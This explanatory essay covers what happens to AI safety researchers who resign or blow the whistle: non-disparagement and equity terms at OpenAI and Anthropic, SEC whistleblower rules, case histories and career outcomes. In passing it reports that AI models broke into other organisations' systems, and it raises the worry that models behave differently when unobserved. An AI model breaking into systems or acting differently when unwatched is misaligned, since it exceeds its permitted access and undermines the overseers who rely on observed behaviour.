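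She gains some freedom to speak, but less than people often assume. The company can no longer dismiss her, and she can criticise it in general terms unless she has promised not to. But her confidentiality agreement normally continues after she leaves. She could say publicly that she no longer trusts the company's safety reports, but revealing her own result of 12 in 200 would be about as risky as before she resigned. This is one reason public resignation statements tend to be vague, and readers usually can't tell whether the writer is withholding specifics or has none to reveal.

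Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality often leave an organisation first, taking away the members who would have complained most. Suppose a team of nine safety researchers votes five to four to recommend delaying a release. If two of the five had resigned in protest the month before, the vote would have been four to three against a delay. The company might then fill their posts with people who knew about the resignations and were not deterred by them.

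A researcher who stays risks losing influence while finding more reasons to stay. Hirschman, writing during the Vietnam War, noted that American officials who opposed the war seldom resigned over it. Their colleagues came to treat them as the resident doubters and could easily discount their predictable objections. The worse the policy became, the more such an official could believe he was needed in his post. A researcher can guard against this by writing down, while she still has some hope, what would make her leave and by when. A second false table would be a reasonable condition for leaving.

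Leaving also achieves less for her than for an unhappy customer. Someone who switches to another brand of car no longer has to drive the bad one, but a researcher who quits an AI company still lives with whatever it releases. If she is leaving to reduce a danger, she needs some idea of what she could do about it from outside.

### Leaving quietly, writing to colleagues or speaking publicly

A quiet exit protects her references and friendships, and harms nobody if she is wrong about the table. However, her colleagues may never learn why she left. People can also misread a prominent person's silence. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his first public message was "I resigned". *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) describes several days of speculation about whether he had been forced out or was protesting against a secret project.

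An internal letter reaches the people best able to check it. In the example, she could tell colleagues which log entry to compare with the published table, a detail she couldn't safely publish. One of them might pursue the question after she leaves. She needs to send the letter before the company closes her account, and only to people whose work already gives them access to the result. She should also expect it to leak, so she should leave out insults and anything dangerous.

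A public statement can warn people outside the company and put pressure on managers who have ignored everything else. Its readers can't open the log, though, so they have to judge the writer instead. It helps them if she is specific about the kind of problem even when she can't give the details:

> I resigned because the company would not explain or correct a published safety result that I believe is wrong. I have reported it to the authorities.

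This statement contains no test data, but journalists and officials who read it will know there is something to look for. They would learn almost nothing from "I no longer believe the company shares my values." The statement is still an accusation, so a lawyer should see it first. Its second sentence has to be true, which is another reason to file the report before resigning.

### What she would lose

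AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages. Suppose she received a grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over 48 months, and she leaves at month 18:

- Kept: $4 million × 18/48 = $1.5 million
- Forfeited: $4 million × 30/48 = $2.5 million

The $2.5 million was pay for work that she will no longer do, and another employer may pay her for the same 30 months. Her loss is the difference in pay between the two jobs, which could be small if she joins a competitor and most of the $2.5 million if she joins a charity. The loss could also be larger, because the shares she gave up would be worth $5 million if the share price doubled.

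Her own grant may be less generous than this example. Many grants vest nothing in the first year, so someone who leaves in month 11 keeps no shares. If she has options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), she often has only about 90 days after leaving to use them, and she may owe tax on shares she can't yet sell.

The schedule also rewards delay. Staying from month 18 to month 24 would bring her another $500,000 in shares, or about $83,000 a month, and someone earning that much can easily find reasons to give the company one more chance. This is another reason for her to decide in advance what would make her leave.

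She may not be able to sell even the $1.5 million in shares. Shareholders in a listed company can sell on any trading day, but a private company usually decides when its staff may sell. It may arrange an occasional tender offer, in which investors buy shares from current and former employees. If the company can choose who takes part, it can exclude her and leave her unable to sell for years. It may also have a right to buy her shares back. Even at a fair price, she would miss any later growth.

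OpenAI's rules once let it limit former employees' share sales and buy back their equity. Newsio (2024), republishing a CNBC report, describes at least two tender offers in which former employees could sell no more than $2 million of shares, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees also typically had to wait months longer to sell. Another clause let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", redeem a holder's interest for fair market value. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees could sell "at the same price" wherever they worked. That may well have been accurate, but under a $2 million limit, a former employee with $10 million in shares would have needed five offers to sell them all.

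In June 2024 OpenAI withdrew the redemption clause and promised to let current and former staff take part equally. Fortune (2024) reported that by December OpenAI had loosened the rules for a new offer, after criticism that earlier ones penalised people who had joined competitors. A stock market listing would remove much of this control, although companies commonly bar staff from selling for the first few months.

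### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI also used vested equity to stop former employees from criticising it. Departing staff received an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade even criticism that revealed nothing confidential. Piper, who broke the story in Vox on 17 May, reported that the clause lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who violated it, could lose all their vested equity.

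Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had left that April, refused to sign. He posted that he had quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He believed refusing would cost him his shares, worth about $2 million. His account helped Piper explain why so few former employees were talking.

OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not cancel it if people declined to sign. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and that he should have known.

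Four days later, Vox published documents that made this harder to accept. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested units. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity, and those papers also allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero. Altman may not have read every clause, so he may have been telling the truth, but he was responsible for what he signed. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, before the press did.

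The documents also show how OpenAI applied pressure. In two cases it gave people seven days to accept long and complicated terms, which was close to California's legal minimum of five business days to consult a lawyer about an exit agreement. When one of them asked for another two weeks, a representative warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". One former employee hired a lawyer and declined the first version. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him that he would be excluded from future tender offers unless he signed. The new threat was consistent with Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, because the employee would still own his shares even if he could not sell them.

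In a letter to former employees on 23 May, quoted by CNBC, OpenAI promised that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. The company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI released most past employees. Companies tend to negotiate mutual clauses with senior people, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most.

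Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he couldn't have known he would when he refused to sign, and most people in his position signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an incomplete list of former staff compiled soon after the release, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements. Only five had publicly reported being free of them. The list includes people who then worked on AI policy or safety evaluation, among them the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Nobody has shown that a clause changed any official's judgement, but a government that relies on a former employee's opinion of a company should know whether a contract limits what that person can say.

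### The complaint to the SEC

A contract that discourages people from going to the SEC can break the law even if the company never enforces it. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler, asking the agency to apply the rule to OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint. The lawyer alleged that OpenAI's agreements barred staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any whistleblower award, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports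 to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

The whistleblower law firm KKC calls the contracts "illegal" in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), but the SEC is not known to have brought a case or reached a conclusion. The allegations resemble conduct the SEC has penalised at other companies. In 2015 the contractor KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement used in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of nobody the statement had silenced. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI's private ownership would therefore not have been a defence.

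The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so a company could lawfully forbid a researcher from criticising it in a newspaper if the agreement clearly let her report to the SEC.

Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures". About nine months later, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would stop employers from making AI workers waive the right to report.

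### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too, but Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic stopped using them routinely from June 2024. It also let anyone who had signed one say so publicly, even if their agreement had required them to keep it secret.

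Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, confirmed that he had signed one of these secret clauses. He left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. Anthropic paid him cash for signing and did not threaten anything he had already earned. He wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered declining the money. When the subject came up on the forum, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it did.

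Offering employees new money for silence is more defensible than threatening to take back money they have already earned. Someone who refuses Anthropic's payment loses nothing they already had, while someone who refused OpenAI's terms risked losing years of pay. But both methods mean the public hears from fewer critics, and a secret clause is worse because people can't take into account a restriction they don't know about.

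### What the agreements provide now

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer put non-disparagement clauses in their standard exit papers, and both have released people from old ones, though they still honour mutual clauses. Anthropic has also promised that such clauses won't stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published standard exit terms, so a researcher there has to read her own agreement.

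These changes don't affect confidentiality agreements, and a company can still propose a non-disparagement clause when negotiating an individual settlement. Such a clause can apply many years later. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting her memoir criticizing the company, because of a severance agreement she signed in 2017.

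A researcher who resigns should ask what she would get for signing the exit papers that she doesn't already own. If she would get nothing, she may have no reason to sign. If the company offers severance pay, she can ask it to remove the clause, or at least to add an exception for safety concerns as well as for reports to authorities. Her lawyer should also read the original share agreement, because the power to exclude her from a share sale may be there rather than in the exit papers.

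### Telling an effect from a coincidence

People who resign publicly hope to change something, and companies often announce safety measures soon afterwards. Some of those announcements would have come anyway. Suppose a company announces a new measure every four weeks on average, at random times. The chance of at least one announcement in the two weeks after any given resignation is:

1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39

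Out of five resignations, about two would seem to have worked only because the company happened to make a change afterward. There is better evidence of the cause if the company says what prompted the change, or if it reverses exactly what the person objected to.

By that standard, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had the clearest effect of any recent departure. Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI dropped the terms he had rejected. His resignation didn't achieve this alone, since nothing had publicly changed in the weeks before the article. Other former employees leaked documents, and current staff were angry that the same terms would one day apply to them. The demand was also unusually easy to meet, because anyone could read the offending sentence and OpenAI could delete it without delaying a product.

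### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

Among the best-known resignations over safety, Leike's came closest to alleging that specific safety work had been compromised. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report his general complaint about OpenAI's priorities. He also wrote that his Superalignment team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

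That complaint could be compared with OpenAI's public promise in July 2023 to commit 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. Fortune reported days after Leike left that the team never received that share. The promise set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have argued that it had three years left to keep it. That argument became weak once OpenAI disbanded the team, which CNBC reported in the same week that Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, resigned.

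Altman said he regretted Leike's departure and acknowledged that OpenAI still had work to do. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then said in a statement that the company had "raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI". In CNBC's account of these replies, neither man explained what had happened to the computing power.

The most direct consequence of Leike's resignation was probably the breakup of his team, which he presumably didn't want. OpenAI moved some of its members to other groups, and by August at least eight more researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune. They may have had their own reasons, and OpenAI might have reorganised the team even if its leaders had stayed, but closing a team is much easier after both its leaders have gone. On 28 May, less than two weeks after Leike's public criticism, OpenAI announced its Safety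 and Security Committee. That could have been a response to him, but it announced at the same time that it had begun training a new model, which would explain the timing equally well.

### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and published the letter he had sent to colleagues, which included the line "the world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his statement that staff constantly face "pressures to set aside what matters most" and mentions his concern about bioterrorism. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving.

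An investigator could do little with Sharma's letter, because he named no specific decision in it. He may have seen managers overrule a particular safety decision, or he may have meant the ordinary pressure of working at a company that competes for customers. Anthropic therefore had no decision to defend or reverse, and no change at the company can be traced to the letter.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week with a New York Times essay objecting to advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses and relationships, creating what she called an "archive of human candor", and she feared that a business built on those conversations would end up manipulating people in ways nobody yet understands. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Tech Brew (2026) reports that she expected commercial incentives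 to weaken that promise. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News's request for comment.

In her essay, she predicts that OpenAI will break its promise but does not report that it has. She also raises the suspicion that the erosion of its principles "may already be underway". Regulators cannot enforce anything on the basis of such an objection, but they can learn from it what to watch. If a later insider finds that advertisers can influence answers, OpenAI's promise will already be on record. The essay is not known to have changed the company's plans.

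### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached far more people. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he posted that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately replied to the agency's questions.

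Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He objected to the companies' direction but didn't claim that either had falsified a test or weakened a safeguard, so the whistleblower laws described earlier would have given his posts little protection even if he had still been an employee.

Within days, two of his colleagues confirmed parts of what he had claimed about beliefs among Anthropic staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, as writing "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety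 team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

Both men made those statements in response to Coxon, so the effect is traceable. The statements also complicate Hirschman's view that a departure weakens the voice of those who remain. Hubinger and Marks stayed and spoke more bluntly than companies usually allow. It probably helped that Anthropic already discussed catastrophic risk openly and that neither man revealed anything confidential.

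Both companies had paused some of their training and testing before Coxon resigned, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems and more than 1,300 staff had signed the July letter. Those pauses should not be credited to him, and there was no immediate sign that he had slowed either company. In the same week, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a considerably more powerful model on 28 August.

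### David Robinson

David Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major model. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He blamed a culture that starts from optimism that problems can be fixed as they arise. According to Business Today, he argued that "the time for trial and error is over" and that AI needs safeguards like those of nuclear power and aviation.

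David Robinson proposed that AI companies rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also said that before building much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He repeated his criticism of the culture on American public radio in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

OpenAI answered that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The pauses and the work with outsiders both began before Robinson resigned. OpenAI had already let METR's staff into its offices after the Hugging Face break-in. His resignation might still affect how far OpenAI takes these measures, but that effect will be hard to separate from the pressure of the incidents.

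Robinson's former job makes his resignation the closest to the invented example. If OpenAI had published a figure like 4 in 200 when its own test found 12, he might have been one of the few people able to notice. Mint and Business Today report no such accusation from him. This is only mild evidence that he knew of no false result, because his duty of confidentiality could have kept him from mentioning one in the essay. A regulator could settle the question by asking him privately whether he stands by every table in the reports he wrote.

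## What happens to careers afterwards

After the researcher in the invented example resigns or loses her job, she needs another one. Few cases at AI companies are public, and most of those are recent, so the best evidence on how she might fare comes from people who exposed wrongdoing in other industries.

### Whistleblowers in other industries

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and spanning 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, helped those of 17% to 30%, and made little difference for 23% to 40%.

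The figures are ranges because news reports and interviews leave gaps. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases and couldn't tell in another three, so the share is between 57% and 67%. At least four people, or 13%, received death threats, and the true share could be as high as 23%.

These ranges don't account for the small sample. Even if there were exactly 17 cases of retaliation, the share among everyone on the lists could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%.

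The lists may mislead in either direction. A researcher whose manager thanked her and corrected the table would never appear on one, so famous cases probably overstate how often employers retaliate. But the sample includes only people whose warnings succeeded, and being proved right can help a career. Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a California energy company, received $2.5 million and became a well-known campaigner. People whose warnings failed may have done much worse. The cases may also differ from those at an AI company, since 43% were in government and the most common industry was intelligence.

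*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the 17 employees identified as having exposed a fraud, 82% alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. This group is also small, and it leaves out anyone who stayed anonymous and may have kept their job as a result.

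### A study of obscure cases

The best evidence on ordinary whistleblowers comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) starts with more than 5,000 such lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, including many that failed and that no newspaper covered.

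Of the 897 employees who first reported the problem internally, 37% said their employer fired them, 16% said it harassed them, and 6% said it demoted them. About a fifth described no retaliation. These claims come from the employees' own lawsuits, so some may be exaggerated.

Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 of the whistleblowers, who took an average of 1.1 years to start another job. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%. Another 21% became self-employed, and the outcomes for the rest were unclear. People who never found work again may be less likely to keep a profile, so these results are probably somewhat too optimistic.

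Dey and colleagues also compared 86 of the whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and position. The whistleblowers' income was 7% to 9% lower afterwards, a loss of up to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there ten years later. But the researchers couldn't see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. This method would not detect even a large pay cut if the whistleblower stayed in the same house.

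For most people, the months without work probably cost more than the lower income later. At the sample's average income of about $75,000, a gap of 1.1 years costs roughly $82,000, as much as earning $6,500 less each year for 12 or 13 years.

The whistleblowers could expect an average reward of about $140,000, but fewer than one in five lawsuits reached a settlement, so most received nothing. Those who were paid waited about four years. An AI safety researcher would rarely have even that chance, because the law covers only fraud against the government. It might apply if the company used the false table to sell its model to a federal agency.

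### Why the retaliation figures differ so much

In a 2011 survey of American workers summarised by CFA Institute, only 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they experienced retaliation. The share in the lawsuits was about 80%. Both figures could be right if people who face retaliation are more likely to sue. For example, if 100 employees report a problem, 22 of them might face retaliation. If 20 of the 100 later sue, and 16 of those are among the 22, then 80% of the people who sue will have faced retaliation.

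The researcher's risk therefore depends on how far she takes the matter. The 22% figure is a better guide when she first asks her manager about the table, and the higher figures are better once the company has ignored her and she is considering a lawsuit. None of these studies covers AI companies. Even in health care, there is little research on how often whistleblowing leads to retaliation, according to a review described in *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations*.

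### Health and family

Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have had these problems anyway.

The evidence on families is mixed. A civic group that interviewed 42 whistleblowers found that several had divorced and had money troubles. Dey and colleagues found no increase in divorce compared with the matched coworkers, but with only 86 pairs they could easily have missed a moderate increase. They also had no access to medical records, so their study doesn't cover depression or anxiety.

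Beri and Baker had the impression that many whistleblowers were highly distressed and that this probably affected their decisions. A researcher should therefore arrange support before she reports, and avoid deciding on a settlement or an interview while exhausted. Seeing a therapist is a good idea, but if she later sues for emotional distress, the company may be able to obtain some of her therapy records.

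Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law, died in November 2024. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. His death is not evidence about the effects of whistleblowing.

### What became of the AI researchers

The table lists the main public cases as of early December 2026. Not everyone in it was a whistleblower, and some left without accusing their employer of anything specific.

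| Person | Exit | What followed | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, December 2020 (disputed) | Founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, December 2021 | New institute |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google, February 2021 (dismissed) | Joined Hugging Face, 2021 | Another company |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, April 2024 (dismissed) | Founded an investment fund, 2024 | Investment |
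| Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI, April 2024 (reportedly dismissed) | Later worked at Anthropic | Rival lab |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 (resigned) | Founded the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027* in April 2025 | New institute |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 (resigned) | Joined Anthropic, May 2024 | Rival lab |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 (resigned) | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | New company |
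| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 (resigned) | Joined Anthropic, August 2024; Thinking Machines, February 2025 | Rival labs |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 (resigned) | Independent policy work; launched an institute for AI auditing, January 2026 | Independent research, new institute |
| Robert Gruendel | Figure AI, September 2025 (dismissed) | Sued, November 2025 | Litigation |
| Devin Kim | xAI, September 2025 (dismissed) | Became president of the Center for AI Safety and sued xAI, June 2026 | Nonprofit, litigation |
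| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 (resigned) | Planning nonprofit work, November 2026 | Undecided |
| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang | OpenAI, October 2026 (dismissed) | Publicly criticising OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators, November 2026 | Undecided |

Most of these people did well, but they are in the table partly because they stayed in the news. A list made before the outcomes were known gives a fairer picture. In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* named eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. Five are in the table. Of the other three, Cullen O'Keefe went to the Institute for Law & AI, Ryan Lowe went to the Meaning Alignment Institute, and William Saunders testified to the Senate. So at least seven of the eight went on to other work connected with AI.

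These eight fared better than the people in the lawsuits, but they were unusually employable and left during a hiring boom. Most had resigned, and none is publicly known to have left after reporting a false result to a regulator. A rival quickly hired Leike after he criticised OpenAI's priorities, but that doesn't show that a rival would hire someone who had given a company's test records to the Attorney General.

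Anthropic hired several of OpenAI's critics, which also helped it compete. A researcher who thinks every leading lab is reckless has fewer places to work. Coxon criticised both of his former employers, and The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he now plans to work for a nonprofit.

### People missing from the table

About 14 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Kokotajlo described them as people "individually giving up". Several were prominent enough for the press to name, but most gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether they left over safety or how leaving affected them.

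Others leave safety work without leaving the company. In April 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks, announced that he had become an intern on one of its health care projects. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes him as wanting to return to hands-on work, and nothing suggests that anyone forced him out. But a forced transfer to another team would look much the same to outsiders.

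Junior staff have less of a reputation to rely on. If a researcher is two years out of university and has published little, her next employer may know her mainly through the manager she accused. Contractors can be worse off still, because a company that is unhappy with one can decline to renew the contract, which leaves no dismissal to dispute and probably no news story.

### Visas that depend on the job

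For a researcher on a work visa, losing the job can mean leaving the country. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled employees, normally has at most 60 days after resigning or being dismissed to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. In Britain, the Home Office usually cuts a sponsored worker's remaining stay to 60 days. But the average whistleblower in the lawsuits needed more than a year to start another job, and a researcher with a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint may have to wait 180 days before taking it to court.

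She should see an immigration lawyer before she reports. The 60 days usually run from the last day for which the company pays her wages, so two months of paid notice may be worth more to her than the same money as a lump sum. If the government has approved her employer's green card petition, she may be able to get a temporary work permit on the ground that the employer retaliated.

Beri and Baker suggest giving AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for informants. This would be a useful reform, but currently a law enforcement agency has to request the visa, and Congress allows only about 250 a year. The visas are limited to criminal and terrorism cases, so a researcher who reports a misleading safety table would rarely qualify.

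### How a small field can exclude someone

Companies can keep someone out of a small field without a formal blacklist. A hiring manager can message a friend at a researcher's old company, hear that the researcher was "difficult" and choose another candidate. The researcher would receive an ordinary rejection and never learn why. No public evidence shows that AI companies share a blacklist, but informal exclusion would leave very little evidence.

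A public accusation can have the same effect. OpenAI alleged a breach of trust by Balesni, Korbak and Wang, who say they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A future employer can't tell which account is right, and a cautious one may avoid hiring any of the three.

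California law bars a former employer from using a misrepresentation to stop someone from getting a job, and a victim can sue for three times her losses. But the employer may answer a reference request truthfully, so it can say "We dismissed her for copying files" if that is true, even if she copied them to expose a fraud. The Labor Department also treats blacklisting as retaliation under the whistleblower laws it enforces, though she would need evidence that it happened.

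Investors could make exclusion worse because the same firms often back competing companies. Microsoft and Nvidia have both invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who wants to start a company might worry that her former employer's investors will turn her away. So far there is little sign of this. Sutskever and Aschenbrenner both raised large sums soon after leaving OpenAI.

A researcher who leaves is more certain to lose access to models. From outside, they can test only what the company sells or publishes. Even approved evaluators work on the company's terms. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four can see some internal models, code and training data. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says that OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential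 information, and that Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally.

She also has to pay for computing power. At $2.50 an hour per chip, running 64 chips for 30 days would cost about $115,000. The expense pushes independent researchers towards smaller experiments, openly available models, or policy work that needs no chips.

### What makes it easier

Savings help most, because they let a researcher turn down a bad settlement and wait for a suitable job. If she spends $10,000 a month, a gap of 1.1 years would use up about $130,000 before legal fees. Coxon had this kind of cushion. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but kept his shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

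Companies also find it harder to exclude researchers whose skills are scarce. California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, so a researcher there can usually join a rival the next day. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report that three founding members of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026. They hadn't left OpenAI as safety whistleblowers, so their return is stronger evidence of demand for talent than of forgiveness. That demand could also fall quickly if companies start to automate research.

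Nonprofits may be more willing than companies to hire someone a lab distrusts. Balesni says that OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, of leaking its secrets to the press. Greenblatt denies being the source. METR has since hired him, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Hiring him carried some risk because METR depends on companies for access to their models, but OpenAI still signed its November agreement with METR.

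Public support can help a researcher find work and friends, but it also brings scrutiny. Two senior colleagues backed Coxon within days of his resignation. Two months later, at Stanford University, he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but said he was keeping them because "I like money, bro". After people ridiculed him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. He told AFP he felt "fine", but the agency reported that the intense media attention had taken a toll.

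Grants can pay for work that no company would fund. Gebru's institute began with $3.7 million from foundations, a year after she left Google. A less famous researcher is unlikely to raise that much, but she could apply for a fellowship or join an existing institute. The whistleblower support organisations described earlier can sometimes cover living costs in the meantime. She would do best to ask about funding before leaving, because an application can take months and her salary stops on her last day.
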